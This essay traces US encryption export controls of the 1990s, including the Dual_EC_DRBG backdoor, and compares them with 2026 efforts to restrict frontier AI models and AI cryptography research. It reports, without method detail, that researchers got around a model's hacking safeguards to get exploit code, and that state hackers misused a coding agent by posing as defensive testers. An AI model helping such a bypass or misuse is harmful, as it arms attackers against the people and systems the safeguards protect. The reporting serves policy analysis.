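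The quality of the products is harder to judge. Hoffman and colleagues had bought or downloaded some of them over the years and thought foreign products were, on average, about as good as American ones. The National Research Council committee had been less impressed three years earlier, when it read brochures and manuals from the same collection. One British program accepted keys of a single character. A Danish one allowed only keys that people could type, and the committee expected many users to choose keys equivalent to less than 40 bits. However, it had no reason to think American stand-alone encryption programs were any better.

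Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016) and found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States, including 112 from Germany. About 600 of the entries came from an appeal to readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter, and the rest from app stores, Wikipedia and web searches. The researchers saw no difference in advertised strength between American and foreign products, but they relied mostly on marketing material.

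The later survey provides little evidence about the 1990s, though people often cite the two together. The United States had dropped most of its controls sixteen years earlier, and Schneier and colleagues were arguing against a different policy, a law requiring companies to build in backdoors (deliberate ways for the police to read encrypted data). Their survey does show that the foreign supply didn't depend on a few companies. Very few of the products from 1999 were still on the list, and hundreds of others had replaced them.

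The major powers didn't need any of these products. According to the National Research Council, they designed their own encryption, some of which was unbreakable for all practical purposes, and controls on American products couldn't prevent that. The council thought small companies and poorer governments were more likely to buy what was on the market instead of writing their own. So the controls may have kept encryption from some foreigners who wanted it only moderately, but they failed to stop the determined ones.

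### The products most people used

The controls did better at keeping strong encryption out of ordinary software. The National Research Council concluded that they had slowed the use of encryption around the world, mainly because American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales and the rules clearly limited what encryption they could sell abroad. Foreign companies sold plenty of separate encryption programs, but the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in when they studied the market in January 1996.

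Most people used whatever encryption came with their computer, and large companies, which bought most business software, were unlikely to rely on a free program from the internet without an established vendor. So Schneier is consistent when he says that the rules kept encryption out of Windows for more than a decade but did nothing to stop foreign products.

The rules also discouraged products they officially allowed. Kerberos, a program from MIT, checks the identity of people who log in to a network, and identity checks were exempt from the strict controls. But Kerberos could also encrypt messages, so most sites that offered it removed all the encryption code, including the part the identity checks needed. One company told the committee that it had removed every encryption feature from a product, including exempt ones, because it expected export problems.

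People on both sides agreed that the controls had an effect. The FBI told the committee that they had quite possibly reduced sales of encryption products and slowed their spread, even inside the United States. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, a survey by civil-liberties campaigners, calls export controls "the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption". Alan Davidson, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, complained to Congress that criminals, terrorists and rogue governments had the strongest encryption, while law-abiding people didn't have it in mass-market products. Kehl and colleagues quote this as a reason to lift the controls. It is a good one, but Davidson was also conceding that the controls had worked on most people.

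The committee's finding that the controls had slowed widespread use of cryptography is more believable because the committee wasn't defending the policy. It recommended that the government encourage such use.

It is less clear how much of the delay the controls caused. Americans were free to use any encryption they liked, and most used none. The National Research Council thought the export rules and people's indifference to security were probably both to blame, but it couldn't separate their effects. Comparing Americans with foreigners doesn't help much, because the rules also weakened the products sold in the United States.

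The years after the rules changed in January 2000 are a better test. If the controls had been the main thing holding encryption back, it should have spread quickly once they were gone. It did in online shopping and banking, where customers were sending card numbers, but it took much longer elsewhere. Kehl and colleagues report that American companies moved further towards encrypted web connections, and towards email and messages that only the sender and recipient can read, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of NSA surveillance in 2013. In September 2014, Apple and Google announced that they would encrypt the contents of phones by default. Encrypted pages first made up half of all page loads in the Firefox browser in January 2017.

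Some of this slowness may have been a legacy of the controls, since programmers had spent a decade building systems without encryption. But a repealed rule is unlikely to explain all of a seventeen-year delay. The controls probably delayed encryption in mass-market products by several years in the 1990s, and much of the delay after that had other causes.

### What the controls cost

Companies complained most about lost sales, and nearly all the estimates of those losses came from groups on their side. The Software Publishers Association, the Business Software Alliance and the Computer Systems Policy Project all represented companies that sold software or computers. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, called the controls "indefensible".

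| Who gave the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, citing another group's survey | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | Revenue at risk | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Yearly sales of encryption products at risk by 2000 | $3–6 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Yearly sales of related computer systems at risk by 2000 | $30–60 billion |
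| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | Losses over the next five years | $35–95 billion |

These figures measure different things, and the National Research Council had limited confidence in all of them. It could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, partly because it was hard to decide what counts as a lost sale. A foreign customer who never invites an American company to bid may be avoiding export paperwork, or may just think the product is too expensive. If a customer rejects a spreadsheet program because its encryption is weak, the loss could be the whole price of the program or only the small part that pays for encryption. The committee would say only that the affected market was worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year.

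The German company Brokat is a more convincing example than any of the totals. It started in 1994 and sold software that gave banks' customers 128-bit encryption even if their American browser was limited to 40 bits. Hoffman and colleagues reprint a 1998 passage in which an official advisory committee reported that Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so the Americans had lost the sale of a whole banking system because one component was too weak.

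The controls also harmed security, and some of the harm appeared long after the rules had changed. In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which exploited encryption that companies had weakened in the 1990s to satisfy the export rules. The 1992 deal for easy export limited conventional keys to 40 bits and the public keys used to exchange them to 512 bits. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the two primes can work out the private key. Finding them is far easier than trying every possible key, so a 512-bit RSA key is much weaker than a 128-bit conventional one. By 2015 an attacker could break a 512-bit RSA key within hours.

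Nobody had any reason to use such keys by then, but many websites could still supply them. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the site a list of the encryption methods it can use. In the FREAK attack, somebody who controls the network, for example in a café, changes that message to request the old export-grade method. The site replies with a 512-bit key. The browser should refuse the key because it never requested one of that kind, but a bug in the software on many Apple and Android devices made it accept. The browser then uses the weak key to encrypt the secret that protects the rest of the session. Many sites kept using the same weak key for a long time, so the attacker had time to break it and then read passwords and anything else the user sent.

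Kehl and colleagues cite a report that the bug had left traffic to hundreds of thousands or even millions of websites exposed for more than a decade. In May 2015, researchers found a similar attack, Logjam, which used a flaw in the web's encryption protocol itself to force connections down to export-grade keys. Programmers could have deleted the old code at any time after 2000, so they deserve some of the blame. But without the export rules they would have had no reason to write it, and it endangered people including the Americans whose security the rules were supposed to protect.

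### Other ways to read people's messages

The government kept trying to read encrypted messages after 2000. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019), a history of American encryption policy, argues that the NSA stopped lobbying publicly for regulation and turned to covert methods, which Snowden's documents later exposed.

One of these methods was probably to weaken encryption standards. Encryption programs need random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard that included a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The next year, two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever had chosen its constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output. Snowden's documents pointed to the NSA, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.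 A panel that President Obama had appointed to review surveillance recommended that the government stop undermining encryption standards and commercial encryption products.

The government also kept one of the main benefits of the old rules, a chance to see what American companies were building. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists a review before export, licences for sales to foreign governments, and a system of reports that companies filed after exporting.

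None of this makes the export controls a success. A secret weakness is useful only until somebody finds it, and an agency that could still have kept strong encryption off the market would have had less need for one. But the government lost less by retreating than the phrase "gave up" suggests, because it still had several ways to get at the communications it most wanted to read, even though it could no longer keep encryption weak for everybody.

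### Why the government retreated

If the government retreated because nobody can contain software, it had the same reason to retreat years earlier. PGP had been abroad since June 1991 and was no easier to copy in 1999. The people who wanted to intercept messages didn't think the controls had become useless. *The New York Times*, which Kehl and colleagues quote, reported that the White House lifted the controls against pressure from the Justice Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies.

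Some American officials did see the internet as a problem, and warned in July 1999 that distributing encryption online would make the Wassenaar controls "immaterial". John Gilmore of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who took this to be the view of Attorney General Janet Reno, replied in a message titled *Re: US Urges Ban of Internet Crypto* that Wassenaar had never controlled civilian encryption. As the title suggests, the officials wanted tighter rules, but the White House loosened them less than two months later.

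The lawsuits explain a smaller part of the retreat. Judge Fletcher's ruling in Bernstein's favour came four months before the White House announcement, and the new rules let people publish open source code after merely notifying the Commerce Department. The two were probably connected. But her opinion was about source code that scientists write for one another. It didn't oblige the government to let Microsoft sell finished products with 128-bit keys worldwide, which was the larger concession.

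Commercial pressure fits the pattern of concessions much better. Banks had been able to get strong encryption since before the dispute began. In September 1998 the government eased the rules for electronic banking and health records, among other uses. In August 1999 a subcommittee advising the President on encryption exports told the government to "recognize market realities", since 128-bit keys had become the standard for electronic commerce. Within weeks, the government announced that it would ease the rules for retail products in general. The remaining restrictions fell mainly on sales to foreign governments and armies, which mattered less to companies selling mass-market software.

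Still, companies had been making the same complaints since 1993 and had won only small concessions. Privacy groups had done no better on their own. Nearly all the public comments on the Clipper chip were hostile, and the government adopted it anyway. By 1999 companies and privacy groups had been campaigning together for years and had strong support in Congress. The main House bill to lift the controls, the Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, eventually had 258 sponsors. That was a majority of the 435 members, but short of the 290 votes needed to override a presidential veto if everyone voted. The Congressional Research Service records that committees approved this bill and a similar one in the Senate, but neither went further. By then the White House had conceded most of what the sponsors wanted.

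Kehl and colleagues give this coalition most of the credit and write that victory was not "a foregone conclusion". They work for an institute that campaigns for encryption and were writing in 2015 to rally people against new backdoors, so they had reason to think well of campaigning. But the evidence mostly supports them, though business was the stronger partner. Privacy groups supplied experts, arguments and respectability, while companies could point to jobs and exports at risk, which few members of Congress could ignore during an internet boom.

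The nature of software contributed to this, though not mainly through leaks. The National Research Council pointed out that starting a software company takes less capital than starting a factory, and that one country with weak export rules is enough to produce a competitor. As more foreign companies like Brokat appeared, the controls cost American firms more and kept less encryption from foreigners, which would have happened even if no copy of PGP had left the United States.

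## Can a finished AI model be restricted?

Leaks made PGP impossible to recall, though they may not have been the main reason the government gave up most of its encryption rules. A finished AI model is also a file, made up of its weights, so it too could leak and become impossible to recall. How likely that is depends on what it takes to copy and run the file, and on who has it.

### Copying and running a model

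If a model has a trillion weights, also called parameters, and each takes up two bytes, the file is two trillion bytes, or two terabytes. Printed at 1,500 bytes a page, it would fill about 1.3 billion pages.

| | PGP 5.0 source code | A model with a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Printed pages | 6,000 | 1.3 billion |
| Size at 1,500 bytes a page | 9 megabytes | 2 terabytes |
| Time to copy | 42 minutes on a mid-1990s modem (28,800 bits a second) | 4 hours 27 minutes at one gigabit a second |
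| What it runs on | A home computer | About 25 specialized chips |

Volunteers took about two months to scan and proofread the PGP 5.0 books. At that pace, a printed model would take them 37,000 years, so nobody will smuggle one out as a book. A thief can instead copy the file overnight, and it fits on a drive the size of a paperback. Michael Aaron Cody exaggerates when he writes in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) that a trained model is "transmittable in seconds", which would require a connection of around a terabit a second. Because the transfer takes hours rather than seconds, a company has some chance of catching the thief. If the company lets only ten megabits a second leave the machines that hold the weights, the theft takes more than 18 days.

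Running the copy is harder than running PGP. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding two terabytes of weights takes 25 of them, which cost $750,000 at $30,000 each. Engineers can round each weight to half a byte, which reduces the number of chips to seven but usually makes the model somewhat worse. Most people can't afford even seven chips, though they could rent them. A company or an intelligence service could easily buy them, and one recipient with enough chips can serve thousands of other people over a network.

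In late February 2023, Meta began giving its LLaMA models to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan for anyone to download. Meta's list of approved researchers failed to contain the models, much as the "US only" tag had failed to keep PGP in the United States. But Meta had given copies to outsiders, which a company that only hosts its model doesn't do.

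*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists other ways to get a hosted model's abilities: stealing the weights, buying access through intermediaries, using comparable models from abroad, and distillation, which means training another model on the hosted one's answers. Only theft gives people the original file. Intermediaries let them use the original as long as the provider doesn't notice, and foreign models and distillation give them something similar.

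### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the US government tested whether it could withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was generally available, with safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to a small group of organizations that would use it for defence.

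On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

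The letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) relays the government's side as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

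Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness this narrow, no leading company could release anything new. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set up a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake.

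The order was also legally new. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the department's authority to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

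Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling: Fable 5's weights, its dangerous answers, or all access to it. With PGP there was only the program to control. A control on Fable 5's weights would not have affected ordinary users, who never receive them, but it would have shut out foreign staff at Anthropic, perhaps including people needed to fix the safeguards. The government could stop people from using a model they had never possessed by controlling access to it.

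### The terms of the return

On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to customers the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system, to screen requests, and said it blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The company promised to let officials test important new models and their safeguards before release, to tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also agreed to help write a voluntary industry standard. The Commerce Department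 dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The outcome resembles the encryption settlement of January 2000, which let companies export strong products after a government review. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The government also had influence over companies that had received no such letter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

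### What people concluded from the shutdown

Several commentators see a repeat of the crypto wars. Cody accepts that governments can control chips but thinks they can't control a file, and he cites the Zimmermann investigation and the Clipper chip as warnings. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, also thinks controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, goes further in *The Anthropic Fable Farce*, calling the affair nearly a controlled demonstration that nobody can effectively lock down advanced AI.

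The shutdown of Fable 5 suggests that a finished model can be restricted. The government investigated Zimmermann for about three years without removing a single copy of PGP from anyone's computer. In June 2026 it sent one letter, and Fable 5 was unavailable within hours. Customers couldn't keep using it because none of them had a private copy. A sponsored post by the training company QA, on the website of ISACA, a professional association for information technology auditors, makes the comparison with PGP but also notes that a government can have access to a cloud service withdrawn entirely.

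As with PGP, the government failed to exclude only foreigners. In 1991 that failure let the program spread worldwide, but in 2026 it left Americans without the model too. Goertzel gives good reasons to think passport checks would not have solved this, since criminals already buy other people's verified accounts and can use deepfakes to pass live identity checks. In 2025, Chinese state-backed hackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organizations by passing off the attacks as defensive security tests. But people who sneak into a hosted service still depend on the provider for access. Anthropic detected that campaign and could close the accounts.

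Excluding Americans may have been intentional. Peter Swire, who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, says in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that the government's real aim was to stop everyone from using the model. He compares the order with the encryption rules of the 1990s. Diffie and Landau suspected that those rules, too, were aimed partly at Americans.

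The critics' stronger argument was that people could use other models instead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available throughout, and Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws. Schneier (2026), in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, assumes that other leading models are at most a few months behind and open ones less than a year. He adds that people can close some of the gap with a better "harness", the ordinary software that gives a model tools and directs its work. A company in Prague had used one to reproduce some of Mythos's hacking abilities with a much smaller model. Schneier concludes that a ban delays the problem briefly at best.

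This is closer to the case of Brokat, the German company that sold strong encryption to banks while its American rivals could not, than to that of PGP. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told Scientific American he feared Chinese companies would take the customers who no longer trusted American companies. *Sovereign by necessity?*, which he co-wrote, reports that the French president publicly warned European governments against building on models that might disappear overnight.

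Commey's paper models whom such a delay affects. In his model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). He sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for scattered software defenders, such as volunteer maintainers. After a year, the attackers have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and the defenders have a 50% chance, so withholding the model holds back the defenders more. Amateur attackers with no other source have a λ near zero, so withholding works almost perfectly against them.

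Commey chose these rates for illustration, and he does not conclude that companies should release their models. In his model, more misuse by amateurs or the harm from being unable to recall the weights can outweigh the benefit to defenders. The calculation shows why the dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle with slogans about software, because eighteen days without the model may have protected people from amateurs but given them almost no protection from the Chinese government.

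### Models that anyone can download

No letter from the Commerce Department could have switched off an open-weight model, because its users have their own copies.

The US government accepted this when it first tried to control model weights. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department released the rule described in King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025). According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule required authorization to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, about a tenth of what GPT-6 Astra took. American companies and those from certain allied countries could still send weights to most places. The rule did not cover open-weight models, so a company might need permission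 to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them worldwide.

That distinction is better justified than the one between a printed book and a floppy disk, because restricting weights that are already public achieves nothing, while a closed model's weights are still worth guarding. *Sovereign by necessity?* records that the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, so nobody found out how well it would work. The Commerce Department promised a replacement, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*, but the administration had not put one in place when it turned to Fable 5 a year later.

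How much an open-weight release undermines controls on hosted models depends on how far it lags behind them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For hacking skills alone, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

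The gap can look larger on hard tasks. The British and American government tests of Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, included 41 recent flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a 32-step attack on the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

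Moonshot tried a different kind of restriction with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests, so the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, hoping that the model would never learn the skill properly. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement, probably because a model that is good at programming can work out much of the rest. Unlike a licence or a list of approved users, this restriction is copied along with the file, but someone with enough chips could still train the model on the missing material.

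Only a few companies can afford to train a model close to the frontier, so governments know whom to stop before the next release, an advantage they lacked with PGP. The Chinese government could order Moonshot to keep its weights private, and *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that this would expose countries relying on Chinese models as insurance against American controls. An American order would have to survive a free-speech challenge, though weights are probably easier to restrict than source code. Neither order would affect Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public since 4 November 2026.

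### Where the encryption precedent fits

The crypto wars are a close precedent for published model weights. A weights file is larger than PGP and needs better hardware, but this only reduces the number of people who can run it, and those people can sell access to everyone else.

Stolen weights are less certain to spread than published ones. Zimmermann and the people who spread PGP wanted everyone to have it, but a spy agency that steals a leading model has good reason to keep it secret. The developer would lose control of that copy, but the model might not spread beyond the agency. If the thief were an activist, or the agency were careless, the stolen model would soon be as hard to restrict as a published one.

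The precedent fits hosted models badly. Users of Fable 5 depended on Anthropic for every answer, and the government could order Anthropic to stop providing them. A government could similarly shut down a hosted AGI if the company was within its jurisdiction, still controlled the system, and had not already let the weights out.

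## Can research be held back before it becomes software?

Zimmermann built PGP from methods in published papers. If nobody can recall a program once people have copies, a government might do better to stop the papers, or the research behind them. The NSA has tried this with cryptography twice. From the late 1970s it tried to see American academics' papers before publication, and in 2026 it asked AI companies to stop some of their research.

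### A letter, two secrecy orders and a grant

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) scheduled a symposium with several papers on the new encryption methods. Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, wrote to warn the institute that presenting them might break arms export law. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to a National Academies study, records that the symposium went ahead and the government took no action. Some graduate students let their faculty advisers present their papers, so that the universities would support the presenters if there was legal trouble. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

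The letter caused a short delay. Susan Landau, who later wrote about export controls with Diffie, recounts in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that Rivest stopped mailing out the RSA paper on the advice of MIT's lawyers, then resumed. *Scientific American* had described the system before the symposium in October.

The Patent Office went further. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its professors. Six months later the office ordered him to tell nobody except federal agents how it worked, or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both orders caused a public outcry, and the government had withdrawn them by October 1978. *Stopping Science* (Banisar,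 1999), a hostile history by a privacy lawyer, reports that the NSA called them "mistakes".

NSA staff also suggested to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, that only the NSA could pay for work on cryptography. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for this, but the foundation agreed to let the NSA comment on proposals. In the summer of 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Adleman and Rivest, two of RSA's inventors, and offered to discuss funding the work itself. Landau asked whether the NSA might then classify the results. In the end the foundation funded both men. Adleman's grant required him to report any result that might need classifying and to hold it back for up to sixty days while officials decided. MIT objected to that wording for Rivest's grant and negotiated a change.

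### Voluntary review

The NSA had little legal power over a mathematician who published a theorem. The secrecy orders applied to patent applications, and the Justice Department had advised that the export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint where they covered scientists' ideas. So in 1979 Admiral Bobby Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He warned that open discussion of cryptography endangered the agency's work and asked for an accommodation with researchers.

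In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a nine-member study group that included the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It recommended a trial in which authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the agency could ask for changes, deletions or a delay. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither side had to obey the panel, and nobody had to take part in the trial. Davida cast the only vote against it. He feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory, and thought the NSA should "stay ahead of others" instead.

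The NSA saw a fair number of papers and objected to very few. Foley counts 25 submissions by 1982, Landau 35 after about two years, and Wallerstein about 46 by the time he wrote. Landau and Wallerstein both say the agency raised problems with only two. Landau calls the changes it suggested "minor", and Wallerstein says everyone was satisfied with the outcome. None of the three mentions a paper the agency kept out of print in those years.

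Review put almost no burden on authors, since it ran alongside the journal's own review and nearly always ended in approval. According to Wallerstein, the field also had only a few dozen researchers, most of them colleagues, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the agency knew the subject well enough to judge the papers. He warned that few other sciences were like this.

The NSA also backed the scheme with a threat, telling the study group that it might otherwise ask Congress for legal powers. The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Cryptography* (1982) reported that Inman, by then at the CIA, had twice told scientists that the government might impose restraints if they did not restrain themselves. An NSF advisory panel called the review "unnecessary, unprecedented" and likely to harm American research. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* pointed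 out that atomic scientists had once voluntarily stopped publishing because they saw war coming, and it found no such urgency in cryptology.

The NSA was not satisfied either. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and expected the danger to grow as business interest drew more people into the field. In 1989 it was embarrassed over a paper on fast encryption in software by Ralph Merkle, who worked for Xerox. Xerox executives said the NSA had asked them not to publish it. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that one of the colleagues reviewing the paper passed a copy to John Gilmore, then an independent computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites over Usenet. Merkle disapproved, and the NSA said it had no record of reviewing the paper. Gilmore wrote in his own post (Gilmore, 1989) that the only obstacle was a bureaucracy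 with no legal power over people who followed the published rules, and he faced no charges.

The scheme was still running at that point, and the agency said it approved about 93% of submissions. Ten years later, Banisar wrote that almost no cryptographers submitted their papers except those with ties to the NSA. He gives no figures and gets the date of the study group wrong, but the claim is easy to believe. Far more people were working on encryption by then, many of them abroad or in companies, and they had no obligation to the agency. The threat of a law had also become less convincing after 1987, when Congress made the Commerce Department, rather than the NSA, responsible for protecting unclassified government computers.

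The review seems to have held back little. The ideas Zimmermann most needed, public-key encryption and RSA, were in print before the NSA saw the first manuscript submitted voluntarily.

### The 2026 pause

In 2026 the NSA heard about the research much earlier. VandeHei (2026), in the Axios report *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traces the affair to private conversations that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a federal AI testing centre that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

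VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied by pausing, but *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who say that all three did. One source says Anthropic paused in October, and Google's research nearly stopped in November.

The public learned of the discoveries in December. On 2 December the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their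 methods or the exact dates.

These secret findings are unrelated to the papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November. The findings are weaknesses in encryption already in use, which several post-quantum standards based on the mathematics of lattices are meant to replace. Anthropic published the lattice papers after its reported pause began, so the pause can't have stopped every publication on AI and cryptography.

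According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is now considering more lasting limits:

- People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at significant code-breaking results.
- Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI and Anthropic say they are already adding safeguards of the last kind to both their internal and commercial models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role and called encryption "a little bit of special case".

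### The objections

Critics mostly argue that other people will do the research anyway. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would be free to do what Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of Reuters' sources estimated that the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones.

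Soghoian is probably right about a permanent ban, but a pause can be useful without a monopoly if it lasts until people have replaced the vulnerable encryption. The timing looks tight, because Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own by the first half of 2027, and many organisations will surely take longer. A rival who really was 90 days behind the discoveries of 2026 could catch up before then. The 90 days refers to models in general, though, and the companies made these discoveries with unreleased models, so the real gap may be longer. But a rival now knows there is something to find, and can guess roughly where from the advice to switch to encryption based on different mathematics.

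Some critics think the limits would leave Americans less safe even if they worked. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, a commentary for a technology think tank, argues that users stay exposed to any flaw that researchers are not allowed to look for. Matt Blaze, an outside researcher, found the flaw in the Clipper chip. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts keeping a discovery secret while people fix the affected systems, but opposes slowing discovery. She won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption.

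By her distinction, the 2026 pause is new because the agency asked researchers to stop working, whereas the voluntary review of the 1980s at most delayed publication. Stopping the work reduces what a spy can steal, which keeping finished results secret does not, but it also leaves defenders with fewer warnings. The two companies say they found the weaknesses during tests they run to learn what a model can do before they release it. A model that improves at mathematics will probably improve at breaking codes whether or not anyone checks, so a company that stops checking may unknowingly release a model that can break codes.

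### Conditions in the two periods

| | Late 1970s and 1980s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could do the research | A few dozen academics and company researchers | At least three American companies |
| Publication | Routine, and the basis of an academic career | The companies choose what to release |
| Rivals abroad | Free to work on the same problems | Chinese models perhaps 90 days behind |
| What the NSA obtained | A look at some papers before publication | A pause in the research itself, at some or all of the companies |
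| What it feared | Mainly that foreigners would get better codes | That foreigners would learn to break codes |

Few groups were involved both times, but the researchers had very different reasons to cooperate. An academic who kept a result secret lost the credit for it and risked someone else publishing it first. An AI company gives up little by keeping quiet about a weakness in other people's encryption, and it has much to lose from a quarrel with the government that switched off Fable 5. VandeHei reports that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without announcing it, which he likens to "a secret regulatory regime".

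Foreign competition makes research harder to hold back in 2026 than it was in the 1980s. Landau warned then that American restrictions could not bind researchers in other countries, but it took years for enough of those researchers to appear. Now the competitors already exist, and a two-month delay is a large part of their estimated lag.

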